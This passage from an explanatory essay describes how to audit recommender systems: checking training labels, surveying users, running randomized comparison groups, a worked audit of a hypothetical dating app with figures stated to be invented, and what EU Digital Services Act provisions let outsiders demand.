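The remedy is to compare the label with a more direct measure of the target. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that correcting the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also developed a corrected algorithm, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as much fairer and more accurate. Their study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so other uses of cost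 as a label may do more or less harm.

Checking a label doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as labels, using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. A dating service could survey a random sample of past couples and compare their answers with its label for different groups of members. It could then retrain on the answers and see which members' recommendations change.

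The direct measure can have faults too. Doctors record a chronic condition only after diagnosing it, so a count of conditions depends partly on access to care. The auditor can also miss a bias against a group that nobody thought to compare.

### Ask the people served

People may want things that no label captures, so the auditor should also ask them about what the system chose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this for Twitter, now X. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets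 like each one.

Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the service than a chronological feed did. But participants valued the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations more than the recent ones, and they valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated above a random recent one 52% of the time overall, and 45% of the time among political tweets. The tweets the algorithm chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24.

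When Milli and colleagues reranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. The drawback was that hostility fell mainly because people saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform with more tweets to choose from might get a different result.

The study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also answered immediately, so their ratings show what people want after brief reflection, which may differ from what benefits them later.

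A dating service could copy the design by mixing top-ranked profiles with random eligible ones and asking members whom they would like to meet. Since people can't tell from a profile who will suit them, the service should ask again after any dates. It would still get few answers from members who had already left.

### Keep a comparison group

Only an experiment can show how a ranker affects the outcome. The service randomly assigns some members to a simpler or older ranker and keeps them there until it can see how their relationships turn out. The auditor then compares their success rate with that of the other members.

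This works even if nobody can predict how any one relationship will turn out, because random assignment spreads luck about evenly between large groups. With a 10% success rate and 20,000 members in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The auditor can measure the average effect quite precisely while knowing almost nothing about which members the ranker helped or harmed.

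The test can still miss smaller harms. If a ranker lowered the success rate by 0.3 points, the test would produce a statistically significant result only about 17% of the time. For a service with two million new members a year, that drop would mean 6,000 fewer lasting relationships. By the earlier rule for sample sizes, detecting this harm reliably takes about 160,000 members per group. An auditor should therefore report the range of effects that fit the data, since "no significant harm" may only mean that the test was too small.

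Harm to a particular group can be easier to find. Suppose the same average loss comes from a 3-point drop among a tenth of members. If the auditor chooses that group in advance, the test will detect the drop about nine times in ten. Checking dozens of groups without a plan would produce false alarms.

A long test can also harm people by withholding something they need. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One user in that group, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. Long tests are suited to choosing between rankers that both seem safe. A company should not use them to withhold a protection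 it has good reason to think works, and it should decide in advance what would make it stop a test early.

### A worked audit

Suppose a dating service with 400,000 new members a year says it ranks profiles by the chance of a lasting relationship. It counts a relationship as lasting if both people stop using the app within three months of meeting. The figures in this example are invented.

| Check | Data | Result |
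|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on relationships | 20,000 past couples | R² of 0.020 for the model and 0.015 for one variable; ceiling estimates from 0.03 to 0.09 |
| Influence on the ranking | Logs for 5,000 members | Predicted replies explain 84% of the variance in scores, predicted relationships 6% and other things 10% |
| Label | Survey of 1,000 couples recorded as lasting | 40% of city couples and 15% of rural couples are still together after a year |
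| Members' views | 2,000 members shown top-ranked and random profiles | They want to meet 50% of the top-ranked people and 42% of the others; after a date, 35% and 36% want another |
| Comparison group | 120 cities with 1,000 members each, followed for two years | 9.6% are in a lasting relationship with the current ranker and 10.0% with a random order |

The model captures between 22% and 67% of the achievable accuracy, depending on how high the ceiling is, so the auditor can't say whether a better model would help much.

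Predicted replies affect the ranking more than predicted relationships do. Replacing the relationship predictions with their average changes about two of a member's top ten profiles. Doing the same to the reply predictions changes about seven. That might be acceptable if the owners valued replies this highly, but they say they rank for relationships.

The service needs to correct its label for lasting relationships before giving relationships more weight. Most couples recorded as lasting had not lasted, especially in rural areas, where members may have run out of people to meet. With a larger weight, the ranker would favour introductions that make people give up.

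Members like the look of the top-ranked profiles more, but they don't enjoy the dates more. With about 400 dates of each kind, the margin of error is nearly 7 points, so the test could miss a modest difference. People who agreed to a date are also a selected group.

For the last check, the service gave everyone in a city the same ranker. If cities differ as much as in the earlier example, the 60,000 members in each group provide only as much information as 20,000 members assigned individually would. The current ranker did 0.4 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 points worse to 0.2 points better. The test makes a substantial benefit unlikely but doesn't establish a harm. If the loss is real, it means about 1,600 fewer relationships a year, and the service would need about 265 cities in each group to detect it reliably.

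The auditor can report with some confidence that this ranker mostly optimizes for replies and that its record of relationships is unreliable. The auditor still doesn't know whether members would find more lasting relationships without the ranker.

### What outsiders can demand

Most of this evidence belongs to the company, but in the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives outsiders a right to some of it. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. This duty isn't limited to the very large platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so it could apply to many dating apps. Platforms must also disclose the parameters' relative importance, but a company that only listed its weights could give a misleading picture of what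 determines the ranking.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have stricter duties. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. An outside auditor must also check their compliance every year, according to the law firm Freshfields. In July 2025, Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* listed 19 companies, none of them a dating specialist, though they included Meta, which runs Facebook Dating.

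Researchers can also request these platforms' internal data under Article 40. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), they have been able to apply since 29 October 2025. A national regulator normally has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or explain why it will not.

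The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data researchers can request. They include records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which would help with the influence check and the comparison of groups. A platform can't automatically refuse a request because of its commercial interests, but it can object that the data don't exist, as a dating service could if it never asked which couples stayed together.

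The research must also concern a systemic risk, such as serious harm to mental well-being, so a ranker that is merely bad at finding partners may not qualify. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers involved in EU discussions of the access rules, reports that significant barriers remain in practice. Even access to public data has been a problem, and the Commission reached preliminary findings on this against X in 2024 and against TikTok and Meta in 2025.

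In 2026 the Commission began to challenge recommender systems more directly, although none of the three findings below is final:

- In February, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objected to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and TikTok's highly personalised recommender.
- In July, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) called on Meta to change several features and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".
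- On 6 November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objected that the more people interact with a type of content, the more of it they see, even when it concerns sadness or body image.

If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta contestable.

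An outside audit can establish a lot without a ranker's code, as the November case shows. Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The investigators concluded that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, and they want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. Milli and colleagues' results give this proposal some support, but they also suggest that people may ask for more content that flatters their own side.

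In September, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A platform could avoid relying "solely" on engagement by adding a prediction of children's well-being that hardly varies between videos, but engagement would still determine almost the whole order. To enforce the rule's purpose, regulators would have to measure how much each signal influences the ranking, not just check that a second signal is present.
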